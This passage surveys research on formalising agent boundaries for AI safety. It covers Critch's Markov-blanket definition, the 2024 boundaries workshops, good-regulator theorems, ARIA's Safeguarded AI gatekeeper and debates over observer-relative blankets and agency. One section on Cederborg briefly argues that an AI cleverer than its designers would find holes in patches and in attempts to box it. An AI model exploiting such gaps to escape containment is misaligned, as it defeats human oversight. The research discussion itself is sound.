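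Applying boundaries to bodies also requires choices. Miyazono asked when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary, and whether euthanasia is always a violation if the boundary depends on continued life. Another question was how much of a toxin someone may give another person. People constantly breathe out carbon dioxide near each other, and a little alcohol in someone's food is different from a lot. A measure like infiltration can assign a number to each case, but it can't determine which number is too high. Miyazono still guessed that boundaries that emerge without anyone choosing them might be enough to preserve life.

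### Harm that leaves the boundary intact

Cederborg's main criticism applies no matter where the boundary is. Suppose Bob wants to hurt Steve, and an AI enforces Steve's membrane perfectly. Bob can still create minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer, without telling Steve. Nothing inside the membrane changes, and if Bob already knew Steve, he needs no information from inside it.

A designer could patch this particular hole, but Cederborg argues that patching isn't enough against an AI cleverer than the designers, since it will find holes that no human could. Attempts to keep a clever AI in a box have the same problem. So a membrane can reliably protect Steve only if it prevents such an AI from wanting to hurt him. Cederborg concludes that the membrane must also cover the moment when the AI adopts preferences about Steve, and that Steve must have some real influence over that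 decision.

The argument concerns an autonomous AI that takes its goals from billions of people and gives everyone the same kind of membrane. Steve's membrane can't cover everything he cares about, because if he and a neighbour disagreed about what should happen to a monument they both care about, their membranes would conflict. Giving each person a say over preferences that refer to them, rather than over everything they care about, avoids this conflict. Cederborg presents this as a necessary condition and stresses that it is far from sufficient. Designers can use it to reject any proposal that clearly fails to meet it.

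The point about clever attackers seems right. The extension is harder to define, because a preference can affect Steve without naming him. "Punish all heretics" refers to Steve if he is a heretic, and "protect the monument" may affect him almost as much. The extension also changes what a membrane is. A Markov blanket separates variables in the world, whereas a say over an AI's goals is a right that someone has to grant before the AI exists.

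Another commenter on Lakin's post expected that, under any definition, either someone could easily describe a way to torture a person without piercing the membrane, or the membrane would cover so much that people would pierce each other's all the time. The commenter offered no proof, but every definition proposed so far has one of these problems.

### The February workshop

In *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*, Lakin (2023) invited people with experience in computer security, active inference, embedded agency and cell biology to a meeting in Austin, Texas. The meeting was meant to identify research directions and practical projects for formalising boundaries and using them for safety. Lakin asked what a boundary protocol formally is, which fields already have working theories of boundaries, and how to remove the dependence on physical time from Critch's definition.

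The question about time arose because Dalrymple and Garrabrant both saw a defect in Critch's formulas, which assume a single clock for the whole world. Dalrymple preferred a partial order, which records which events can influence which others and leaves the rest unordered. Garrabrant wanted to remove time from the definition's foundations, drawing on work about how reasoners come to know logical facts. Dalrymple thought this would be better still, but even harder to work out.

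The workshop ran from 10 to 12 February 2024. Lakin lists 13 participants, including Critch, Dalrymple, Garrabrant, Demski, Beck, Miyazono and Manuel Baltieri. Several of the participants had proposed rival definitions. The Foresight Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and the donor Blake Borgeson funded the workshop, and the blogger Scott Alexander granted a further \$40,000 for boundary projects and workshops. Miyazono later said the workshop's purpose was to get a sense of what one might want to do with boundaries.

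A working group at another Foresight event tried to make boundaries usable in practice. According to the Foresight Institute's *Working Group 3*, the group discussed using Markov blankets to find boundaries from correlations, and describing those boundaries so that humans can understand and respect them. It suggested reinforcement learning and human feedback as tools.

### The April workshop

The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop, held in Berkeley that April, had the narrower goal of making definite design decisions and producing a concrete model. The organisers invited more mathematicians, and Miyazono estimated that about 40% of the participants came from applied category theory and another 40% from artificial life. Few people attended both workshops, and Dalrymple couldn't attend the second.

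Biehl opened with a talk, and one group then tried to describe gliders as systems whose next state isn't fully determined. On the second morning, Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on control theory that participants liked so much that they spent the rest of the workshop on related ideas. The workshop produced short write-ups, including Biehl's note on gliders, another on generalising the law of requisite variety, a post on nondeterminism and one on vocabulary. Under the law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. The workshop didn't produce the concrete model of boundaries that the organisers had hoped for.

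Miyazono did much of the moderating, and described believing "I knew enough math" for the job as "probably my greatest act of hubris" since founding Atlas Computing. The organisers had wanted a model definite enough to be useful, and Miyazono admitted that this raises the question of what it would be useful for. Concrete problems were becoming clearer, but solving them might lead far from Critch's four-part division of the world.

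Miyazono raised a problem with scientific models that describe the same events in different terms. If a cell biologist and a chemist each define a boundary violation in their own model, we would want to know that both have identified the same violation. A safety check that relies on many models at once would need this assurance.

The post on vocabulary, from the Topos Institute, explains part of the difficulty. After Virgo's talk, a small group listed all his key words and symbols, and discovered that they didn't agree on what these meant. Virgo had been thinking of sets and functions, while others were silently translating his symbols into different branches of category theory. Discussions that seemed to be about boundaries turned into negotiations over words like "system". The post proposes that the organisers of any future workshop fix such words in advance, and offers these definitions:

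- An interface is a type, which specifies how something can connect to other things.
- A system is an object that has a particular interface.
- An interaction is a way of connecting several interfaces so that the result has an interface of its own.

If $\phi$ is an interaction and $S_1,\dots,S_n$ are systems with matching interfaces, then $\mathsf{Sys}(\phi)(S_1,\dots,S_n)$ is the larger system they form together. For example, a robot's interface could have camera images as input and wheel commands as output, and the warehouse's would be the reverse. The interaction connects each output to the matching input, which gives a single closed system.

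The definitions are general enough to cover many kinds of dynamics, but they don't yet define a boundary. The post lists what is still missing from Virgo's talk, including a state space, time, and what it means for something to be part of a system. The last of these is the most important for defining an agent's boundary.

### Regulators and their models

Virgo's talk was about Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator keeps something within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The claim is relevant to boundaries because "boundary" can also mean the limits within which an organism survives. Miyazono came away from the workshop thinking that such limits needed a different name, perhaps "viability regimes", with "membrane" kept for whatever separates an agent's body from its surroundings.

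In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a new version of the claim. The agent is a Moore machine, like the glider in Biehl's note, with state $x$, action $r(x)$ and next state $u(x,s)$ after a sensor value $s$. The environment takes its own state $y$ and the action, and returns its next state $y'$ and the sensor value, so $e(y,r(x))=(y',s)$. An observer chooses a good set $G$ of pairs $(x,y)$ that count as acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ that the pair never leaves once it is there.

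The set $R$ also gives the agent something like beliefs. When the agent is in state $x$, we can interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states

$$\psi(x)=\{y : (x,y)\in R\}.$$

Suppose a warehouse door is open and closed at alternate time steps. A robot has one bit of memory that flips at every step, and it drives when the bit is 0 and waits when it is 1. The only bad situation is driving while the door is closed. If the robot and the door start at (0, open) or (1, closed), they alternate between these two pairs forever, so the two pairs form $R$. Then $\psi(0)$ is "open" and $\psi(1)$ is "closed". The robot has no sensor, but we can still read its memory as a correct belief about the door.

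Virgo and colleagues prove that the pair never leaves $R$ exactly when these beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. For every state $x$ and sensor value $s$,

$$\{y' : (y',s)=e(y,r(x))\text{ for some }y\in\psi(x)\}\subseteq\psi(u(x,s)).$$

The left side is everything that could be true of the environment after the action and the new sensor value. The new belief must include all of this but may include more, which allows the agent to forget. The theorem covers only starting points in $R$. If the robot starts out of step, it drives at the closed door every other time, and its "belief" is always wrong.

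The theorem applies to every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They don't yet have a measure of how far a system is from the trivial case. Critch's definition has a similar difficulty with rocks.

The theorem doesn't locate the agent's boundary either. Someone has to decide which system is the agent, where it ends and what it is trying to do, and Virgo and colleagues say that none of these seems to be an inherent property of the system. In the warehouse example, we could just as well call the door the agent and interpret its position as a belief about the robot.

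Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues had published a related result a few months earlier in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025). The internal model principle, a family of results in control theory, holds that a controller that can counteract a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them. In their paper, one system models another if the first behaves like a simplified version of the second. They show that, in the setting the principle covers, such a model can also be interpreted as a set of beliefs that change consistently.

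They also defined "system" and "interface" at the start, as the Topos post had asked. A system has states, inputs and a rule for updating its state, and its interface consists of its inputs and all its states. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it exposes everything inside the system to other systems, so a boundary hides nothing. The later theorem removes this restriction, because each side receives only the other's actions or sensor signals.

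Neither paper defines a boundary violation, but the set $R$ could be used to test for harm in a way that would handle the food case better than Dalrymple's test. Let $G$ contain the situations in which a person is alive. Someone who destroys all the person's food leaves them in $G$ for now, but moves them out of the largest possible $R$, because they will starve. Keeping a cure from someone who is dying doesn't move them, since they were already outside $R$. The test would need a time limit, because everyone dies eventually. It would also need a protocol for consent, because it covers harm but not autonomy, and would allow a surgeon to operate on an unwilling patient as long as the operation went well.

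### Boundaries in the UK programme

This work might have been used in Safeguarded AI, the programme that Dalrymple began at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2024. The programme originally aimed to have AI systems work in important industries under mathematical safety guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" to check what they did.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the programme and put the £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He no longer saw much value in funding specialised AI, since general models would soon have many of the same abilities. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple then became a technical advisor, Nora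 Ammann took over as director, and the applications shifted towards cybersecurity.

The revised plan, which Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, doesn't mention agent boundaries, membranes or Markov blankets. Its example of a safety requirement is a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. The comparison resembles Dalrymple's definition of piercing, but the people who write the requirement now decide what counts as harmful. The plan includes research on how to learn and combine the preferences of those affected, work that boundaries were supposed to make unnecessary.

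Ammann's plan no longer includes boundaries, but it still relies on category theory to combine different kinds of models. Its reading list includes a 2026 paper by David Jaz Myers, whose systems theory the Topos post builds on, and Matteo Capucci, who co-wrote both regulator papers. The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress, so the removal of boundaries isn't evidence that anyone tried them and found they didn't work.

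## Whether the boundary lies in the world or in the observer's model

People agree on where a property line runs, but a cell's membrane seems not to depend on observers, since cells had membranes for billions of years before anyone described one. Mathematical definitions are supposed to find boundaries like the membrane, yet each starts from variables, probabilities and time steps that somebody has chosen. If a different choice would move the boundary, it may be observer-relative, meaning it belongs more to a description of the world than to the world itself.

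### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

In the best-known version of this worry, Bruineberg and colleagues argue that writers on active inference use the name "Markov blanket" for two different things. The first, which they call a Pearl blanket, is a feature of a statistical model. A modeller can use it to identify which variables to ignore when estimating another one, but it does not imply a boundary in the world. The second is a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. They call this a Friston blanket, a name they credit to Martin Biehl.

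The two notions are used for different projects. A neuroscientist who estimates brain activity from a scanner's readings is performing "inference with a model" from outside the system. In "inference within a model", the agent is part of the network, and the aim is to explain when that part comes to infer the state of the rest. Friston attempts this with his simulated soup of particles.

Anyone who wants to use a blanket to show where an agent ends therefore faces a dilemma. They can keep to Pearl blankets, which are mathematically sound, but every variable in every network has one, so having one doesn't distinguish agents from anything else. Or they can claim that the blanket is a real edge, which requires premises that the mathematics doesn't supply, such as that the internal states make up an agent, or that the world itself has the structure of the network. The claim then depends on those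 premises, and the success of Pearl's method in statistics is not evidence for them.

Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the confusion with a 2019 paper in which Ramstead and others described themselves as "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries". Ten pages later, Ramstead and others describe "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens", inside larger blankets that extend into the universe. If a researcher can place a blanket at any scale, the system hasn't carved out that boundary itself.

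### A tap on the knee

One of their examples shows how many blankets a simple network offers. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the stretch sends a signal to motor neurons in the spinal cord, which make the leg kick. The patient can also kick on purpose. The network has seven variables:

$$I_d\to H\to S\leftarrow C\leftarrow I_p,\qquad S\to M\leftarrow K.$$

$I_d$ and $I_p$ are the intentions of the doctor and the patient, $H$ is the hammer's blow, $C$ is the command from the patient's brain, $S$ is the activity of the spinal neurons, and $M$ is the leg's movement. $K$ is an independent cause of the movement, such as another person kicking the leg. Pearl's rule gives a different blanket for each choice of which variables are inside. Bruineberg and colleagues discuss the first two rows of this table, and the third row applies the same rule to a group.

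| Chosen inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's command ($C$) | $I_p$, $S$, $H$ | $I_d$, $M$, $K$ |
| Spinal neurons ($S$) | $H$, $C$, $M$, $K$ | $I_d$, $I_p$ |
| Intention, command and neurons ($I_p$, $C$, $S$) | $H$, $M$, $K$ | $I_d$ |

If the inside is the command from the patient's brain, the doctor's hammer is part of the boundary and the patient's own leg movement is part of the environment. If the inside is the spinal neurons, the command and the hammer are both sensory states. Bruineberg and colleagues ask whether the neurons are then inferring the doctor's intentions from the hammer, which would make them "a highly unusual kind of agent".

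The last row looks much more like a patient, with a blow coming in and a movement going out, although the boundary still includes the stranger's kick. But we get this row only if we decide beforehand which variables make up the patient.

The blanket also changes when someone adds detail to the model. The hammer doesn't touch the spinal neurons, so a finer model would put the stretch of the tendon between $H$ and $S$. The stretch would then replace the hammer in the neurons' blanket, and adding the nerve signal that the stretch sets off would replace the stretch in turn. Each refinement brings the boundary closer to the neurons, and Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that there is a well-defined last step.

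These blankets don't contradict each other, however. The hammer can screen off the doctor's intention from the neurons while the tendon screens off the hammer from them. One can divide a causal chain at many points, and all the resulting boundaries can be real.

A more troubling case is one where a coarse description destroys a blanket altogether. Suppose the doctor intends either a hard tap or a light one, with equal probability, and always delivers the intended force. A hard tap makes the leg kick with probability 0.9 and a light one with probability 0.5. If the model records only that the hammer struck, the doctor's intention still helps to predict the kick, and the leak is

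$$h(0.7)-\tfrac12\big[h(0.9)+h(0.5)\big]\approx 0.15\text{ bits},$$

where $h$ is the binary entropy. If the model records the force, the leak is zero. The hammer is therefore a blanket under one description and not under the other, with the same doctor and the same knee.

Bruineberg and colleagues add that the available data limit how a system can be described. A brain scanner that measures activity in small blocks of tissue can't support a model of single neurons, so no blanket in a model built from its data will follow a neuron's edge. This part of their case is weaker, because it shows only that what we can learn about an edge depends on our instruments. The neuron's membrane is in the same place whichever scanner we use.

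### Replies to the dilemma

The journal published the article with 35 commentaries, including Nave's on organisms that rebuild their boundaries and one by Virgo, Rosas and Biehl on sensorimotor history. Several commentators argued that blankets are more than tools.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction between the two kinds of blanket but think it has no sharp dividing line. A scientist can start by using a blanket as a mere tool, then add knowledge about the particular boundary, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. As the model's causal claims become more specific, its blanket gradually becomes a claim about the world. On this view, the added assumptions are part of the explanation, and the blanket still contributes by specifying which part of the model concerns the boundary.

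This describes well how science usually proceeds, but it doesn't settle which boundary the refinements will lead to, since one could refine a model of the spinal neurons and a model of the whole patient equally far. Seth and colleagues offer a more useful test for a related question, whether a system has a model of its surroundings. They consider this hypothesis justified if it leads to predictions that nobody would otherwise have made. The same test could apply to boundaries. Someone who draws the boundary around the patient predicts that the doctor's intention will make no difference once the force of the hammer is fixed, and an experiment could show this to be false.

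In *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, Sánchez-Cañizares (2022) argues that blankets can be the actual boundaries of systems. Whether they are depends on how physics distinguishes a system from its environment, and he thinks that problem requires a metaphysical foundation and a realist view of science. Bruineberg and colleagues had already said that a real boundary would need metaphysical premises, so his argument accepts one side of the dilemma more than it resolves it.

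Another commentary argued that a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to supply a single boundary, and that needing further assumptions to pick one doesn't make the choice arbitrary or the boundary a mere tool. Biology gives this view some support. A liver cell and the liver both have edges, and the existence of one edge doesn't make the other imaginary.

Clark had already welcomed the idea that there are multiple boundaries, in a dispute with the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. Hohwy draws the mind's boundary where sensory receptors deliver their signals and where the spinal cord receives the brain's commands. In his view, the mind has to infer everything beyond that boundary, including most of the body. Clark replies that which boundary a theorist stresses depends on what the theorist wants to explain.

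Clark's example of embodied thinking shows that such a choice can still be better or worse. In one experiment, people pressed a button when they had finished reading a sentence such as "your closest friend has just been hospitalized". Botox injections that stiffened their faces slowed their reading of emotional sentences. In a follow-up study, a gel that increased feedback from facial movements sped up participants' reading. Our interests determine what we try to explain, but the experiments help determine where to draw the boundary. If we want to explain how people read such sentences, a boundary that leaves out the face omits part of the process.

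### The observer's choices in Critch's definition

Critch hoped that very different observers could agree on boundaries, because mutual information means the same thing to all of them. It does, and its value stays the same even if an observer renames the states within each factor. But to apply the definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the observers must first agree on a factorization of the world, a probability distribution $\phi$ over histories, a time step, a way of combining leaks at different times, and a limit on acceptable leakage.

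The choice of $\phi$ can make every boundary perfect. In a deterministic world, the complete present state fixes the next one, so nobody who knows $V$, $A$, $P$ and $E$ has any uncertainty left. Infiltration at each step then reduces to

$$I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)=H(V_{t+1},A_{t+1}\mid V_t,A_t,P_t),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The measured leak is simply how unsure someone would be about the system's next state if they knew only its present one. If $\phi$ also assigns probability 1 to a single starting state, the whole history is certain and nobody is unsure of anything. Infiltration is zero, and so is exfiltration by the same reasoning. This holds for every factorization, including one whose inside is half a robot and part of a shelf.

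A memory bit with no protection shows the effect. Suppose its next state $V'$ always copies the environment bit $E$, bypassing the boundary, and the system's present state gives no information about $E$.

| Probability that $E=1$ | Infiltration |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits |
| 1 | 0 bits |

The wiring is the same in every row. If someone switched $E$ from 1 to 0, the memory would switch too, even in the last row.

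A person's boundary is nothing special to an observer who can predict them, because any other way of dividing up the world would work as a boundary just as well. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* touches on this when it notes that people who feared being predicted, and didn't want to be, would probably take "evasive maneuvers". A person is then sovereign only relative to observers who can't model their inside. This is awkward for anyone who wants boundaries to protect people from very capable AI, because a definition based on the AI's own probabilities would give the least protection against an AI that can predict people in detail, which is the kind that worried Dalrymple.

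A second problem arises whatever the probabilities are. If the environment has only one state, knowing that state tells us nothing new, so infiltration is zero. If the viscera has only one state, exfiltration is zero for the same reason. In an extreme version of these trivial factorizations, the inside is the entire world, and the boundary and the environment have one state each. Infiltration and exfiltration are then both zero, because the boundary and the environment never change.

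In the earlier example of a world with 17 possible states, only one of the four factors can have more than one state. Each measure compares the present state of one factor with the next state of other factors, so at least one side of the comparison is always constant. Every factorization of that world therefore has zero infiltration and zero exfiltration.

Minimizing leakage can't be the rule for choosing a factorization, because trivial factorizations always minimize it. One could require the inside and the outside to have some minimum variety, but somebody would have to choose the minimum. Dividing leakage by the uncertainty of the system's next state doesn't help either, since in the worst cases this gives $0/0$. Critch also asks for a decision-making process that perpetuates itself, but a factor that never changes meets this requirement perfectly with the rule of staying as it is.

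### A glider under fire

One critic of Critch's definition ran into the problem of choosing $\phi$ while planning to apply the definition to Lenia, a smooth version of the Game of Life in which cells can take any value between 0 and 1. Lenia also has gliders, and the robust ones seem to have a boundary because we can imagine many disturbances, such as a bullet, that would leave them intact.

If $\phi$ covers only worlds in which a lone glider moves off in a random direction, almost any boundary may have low leakage, because so little happens. The critic calls this "accidental boundary-ness". If $\phi$ also includes bullets and other patterns, accidental boundaries will leak when something hits them, while a robust glider's boundary will hold. But then someone has to decide which disturbances to include. It seems wrong, for example, to give much weight to starting states arranged so precisely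 that everything dissolves into noise.

A robot in an armoured casing and a cardboard box with a switch inside illustrate the two kinds of boundary. At every step, a gun fires at each of them with probability $g$. The casing stops the bullets, but any bullet that hits the box flips the switch. If the environment includes whether a bullet is on its way, infiltration is always zero for the robot and $h(g)$ for the box. With no gun, the box has zero infiltration, like the robot. Its infiltration is 0.08 bits per step at $g=0.01$ and one bit per step at $g=0.5$. If the gun fires at every step, infiltration is zero again, because the switch also flips at every step and can be predicted without seeing the bullets.

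The largest possible leak over all values doesn't depend on a choice of $g$. It is 1 bit for the box and zero for the robot, but this worst case would have to include dynamite as well as bullets, and then the robot's casing would fail too. Nothing has a boundary if we count everything that could happen, though a boundary can look perfect by luck if we count only what actually happens.

The critic proposes a remedy between these extremes, which is that the distribution should come from the stable mechanisms of the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a limited supply of food. A glider dodging a bullet then counts because some mechanism produces bullets, while a world dissolving into noise doesn't count if no mechanism would produce it. The critic also suggests finding boundaries by intervention, as in *Discovering Agents*, and guesses that we will need separate measures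 for informational and causal separation. The unprotected memory bit supports this guess, since its informational leak can be zero while its causal link to the environment is unchanged.

Grounding $\phi$ in mechanisms still requires someone to choose the variables and decide how long a mechanism must last to count as stable, since the gun may rust within a century. But it makes disagreements easier to settle, because two people who disagree about $g$ can count the shots.

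### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the worry from boundaries to agency as a whole. They start from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and others, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that nobody can tell whether a system meets any of these conditions without making a prior commitment:

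| Condition | What someone has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Where to draw the boundary | A person using a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person |
| Source of action | Which causal variables to use | A wall that falls over when a wrecking ball hits it |
| Goals | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° |
| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs |

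Together, the four choices make up a reference frame. The thermostat example shows why the choice about goals is needed. We could say that the broken thermostat has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. A related result concerns inferring goals from behaviour. If a system's goal is to maximize a reward that is zero whatever happens, then everything the system could do is optimal. This goal is therefore consistent with the behaviour of any system, and ruling it out takes a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

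The choice of boundary may differ in kind from the other three conditions. A person with a stick weighs more than the person alone, but that does not make weight relative to an observer, because we have weighed two different things. Similarly, someone who moves the boundary may be describing a different agent rather than disagreeing about the first one. Abel and colleagues recognise this and reply that their argument would still hold on the other three. That may save their conclusion about agency, but it leaves the relativity of boundaries less certain. The remaining question is whether anything in the world favours one boundary over the others.

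Abel and colleagues also call the choices "arbitrary", which their examples don't support. A result can depend on a choice without being arbitrary. A town's altitude depends on where we set zero, but La Paz is higher than Amsterdam wherever we set it. The speed of a passenger walking through a train depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but we can get the second speed by adding the train's speed to the first. Physicists can accept results that depend on the reference frame because they have rules like this for converting between frames.

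Abel and colleagues don't provide any. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames to future work. For one of the choices, however, Critch's measure already has a conversion rule. Suppose two people disagree about whether some component $X$ of the passive boundary really belongs to the environment. Let $P_0$ be the rest of the passive boundary. The chain rule for mutual information gives

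$$\text{Infil}_{X\text{ outside}}=\text{Infil}_{X\text{ in boundary}}+I\big((V',A');X\mid V,A,P_0\big).$$

In the robot example, the sensor copies the obstacle and the memory copies the sensor, each correctly with probability 0.9. If we count the sensor as part of the boundary, infiltration is zero. If we count it as part of the environment, the information the memory gets from it counts as infiltration, which rises to $1-h(0.1)\approx0.53$ bits. Two observers who draw the boundary differently report different numbers, but each can calculate the other's, and they agree about everything the robot does.

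The rule doesn't determine which of them is right to include the sensor. There is also no comparable rule for two people who disagree about $\phi$, because the boundary may leak only in a history that one of them considers impossible.

### Looking for agency in the system itself

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. As it stands, this is an objection to the conclusion and doesn't identify a mistake in the argument. A quantity can depend on a choice and still be objective enough for practical use, as altitude is for pilots even though it depends on the choice of reference level.

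Kagan and colleagues instead classify systems by how they process information. A Class I system maps inputs directly to outputs and has no memory. A Class II system has a memory but transforms its inputs by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the system's own activity changes the rule. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, although being in Class III isn't enough.

The classes seem to depend on what happens inside a system, but they also depend on how someone describes it. Let a system have a state $x$, an input $i$ and adjustable settings $w$, such as the strengths of connections between neurons. The settings determine how the state changes, and they change too:

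$$x'=f_w(x,i),\qquad w'=g(w,x,i).$$

If we regard $f_w$ as the rule, the rule changes and the system is in Class III. But if we count the settings as part of the memory and write $X=(x,w)$, then $X'=F(X,i)$ for a fixed function $F$, and the same system is in Class II. A small version of this problem appears in Kagan and colleagues' own examples. They list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although engineers commonly use both names for the same kind of device.

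The classification also presupposes a boundary, because one must decide what counts as an input before describing what a system does to its inputs. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a system and its environment is fuzzy, especially when systems are nested. Their proposal could still be useful for comparing systems whose inputs, outputs and settings everyone agrees on, such as two electronic circuits.

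López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to distinguish agents from other systems by how they maintain themselves. They observe that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have steady-state descriptions of the kind used in active inference, so such a description can't distinguish organisms from the rest. They also warn against ascribing agency to a system just because an observer can identify a state it tends to return to. A user or designer gives a thermostat its function, whereas a cell's enzymes and membrane channels help maintain the organization that produces them.

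They therefore treat Markov blankets as tools for modelling an organism once we have identified it by other means. In their theory, a system is autonomous because it regenerates the structures that constrain its own processes, while matter and energy flow through it. The structures decay and the system rebuilds them, each at its own pace, so the theory has to describe how the system changes over time.

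Requiring a system to rebuild its own boundary gives us a reason to prefer one boundary over another. A cell rebuilds its membrane but not the microscope slide underneath it, so the membrane belongs to the cell and the slide doesn't, even if a suitable probability distribution would make the slide a Markov blanket. The criterion also excludes the rock that met Critch's formal conditions, because a rock doesn't replace what it loses to erosion.

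López-Díaz and Gershenson don't claim that their criterion is independent of the observer. They note that a structure's role in an explanation can change with the scale and with what we want to explain. Even so, once two biologists have agreed to study a cell, they can block the supply of new material and wait, to find out whether the cell had been rebuilding its membrane. The criterion is harder to apply to a warehouse robot, which rebuilds none of its parts. Either the robot has no boundary of its own, or its boundary has to include the technicians who maintain it.

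## Whether a boundary definition brings back the Cartesian split

Boundary definitions were meant to replace the Cartesian split, in which agent and environment are separate from the start. But these definitions also begin by dividing up the world, which invites the following argument:

1. Applying the definition requires a factorization of the world's state into an inside, a boundary and an outside.
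2. The factorization stays the same for all time.
3. Nobody can choose the right factorization without already knowing where the agent is.
4. So the definition assumes a split between agent and environment, which it was supposed to derive.

### Testing the premises

Critch's definition requires a factorization, and many other theories of agency start with one too. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) first divides the world's states into the agent's and the environment's. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated creatures, treats the agent as a predefined set of nodes and acknowledges that a more basic account of agency would need a way to find that set.

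But a factorization isn't necessarily a Cartesian split. In the standard model, the theorist writes one function for the agent and another for the environment, and the world is the result of the two taking turns. Critch instead starts with a single law for the whole world, which gives the probabilities of the next world state. The factorization is a way of dividing that state into parts, and the law may or may not factor along the same lines.

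We can write the standard model in Critch's terms by putting the agent's memory and policy in the viscera $V$. Infiltration and exfiltration are then zero under every probability distribution, because neither side's function takes the other side's hidden state as an input. The Cartesian split is therefore the special case of Critch's model in which the boundary can never leak.

Suppose that, with probability 0.01 at each step, a technician bypasses a robot's sensors and overwrites its program with one of 1,024 programs chosen at random. The technician's decision is part of the environment, so infiltration is about 0.18 bits per step. Critch's model can represent and measure this overwriting, so it isn't dualist in the sense that Wyeth and Hutter apply to AIXI.

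The premise that the factorization is fixed for all time is also true, but each factor's state can change. Demski and Garrabrant say that Alexei, their video game player, can treat himself as "an unchanging indivisible atom". Viscera aren't like that, because the world can damage or rewrite them. A fixed factorization can even track a robot as it moves around a circular aisle, although it fails for Biehl's two gliders.

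A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* asked how the definition handles a baby that gradually acquires boundaries, or a dying person who gradually loses them. One answer is to measure leaks over a limited period, as Critch does for description error. If a robot works for 900 steps without leaks, then lies wrecked for 100 steps, leaking 1 bit per step, its average infiltration is 0.1 bits per step over the whole period but zero while it works. The boundary can begin and end even though the factorization doesn't. The baby is still a problem for this answer, because its factor would have to exist before conception.

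The third premise, that we must already know where the agent is, is false in principle, because we could list every factorization and test each one. But the list would be very long. A world with only 16 states has $15!$, or about 1.3 trillion, factorizations into $V$, $A$, $P$ and $E$ with two states each. If the world comes as four given bits and we only have to assign a role to each, there are just 24. Garrabrant complains in *Boundaries vs Frames* that starting from a world already divided into objects is "starting with half the problem already done". He adds that this argument is weaker than it sounds, because dividing the world into objects and drawing a boundary are different kinds of operation. In the 16-state world, though, being given the bits eliminates far more than half of the search.

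Testing every factorization also wouldn't identify the agent, because trivial factorizations never leak. In practice, people choose a factorization with an agent already in mind. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* clearly does this. It divides the agent's states into those "which the agent does and does not have agency over", so the charge of bringing back the Cartesian split fully applies to its definition.

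Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, describe a related problem. If an external agent has to define the difference between a system and its surroundings, something else must define that agent, and so on without end. One proposed solution is that a system must determine its own boundary. Ohmura and colleagues set the problem aside and treat the distinction between system and environment as a prerequisite for explaining how actions begin. The regress arises only if drawing a boundary creates it. If the boundary already exists, as a coastline does before it is mapped, an observer can describe it without anyone first defining the observer.

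### How far the reply succeeds

The best reply to the charge is that Critch's boundary is part of the physical world. It follows the same law as everything else, leaks by a measurable amount and can be destroyed, and the system itself maintains it. None of this is true of the interface in the standard model. We can compare the two models on the four requirements for a definition:

| Requirement | Standard model | Critch's definition |
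|---|---|---|
| Pick out the agent from a description that doesn't mention agents | No | No, but it can test a proposed factorization |
| Give a number for leaks | No | Yes |
| Follow the agent through change | No | Partly: it can handle damage and some movement |
| Distinguish inputs from outputs | Only because the theorist labels them | Yes, once someone has said which side is the inside |

The claim about self-maintenance is the weakest part of the reply, because a rock also satisfies Critch's formal condition.

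One part of the Cartesian split is also worth keeping. Garrabrant describes the main problem of decision theory as working out how to think of the world as a function of your actions, and a factorization provides such a function. Let $G$ be the set of the agent's possible states and $E$ the set of the environment's. If $W\cong G\times E$, then each environment state $e$ gives a function

$$g\mapsto(g,e),$$

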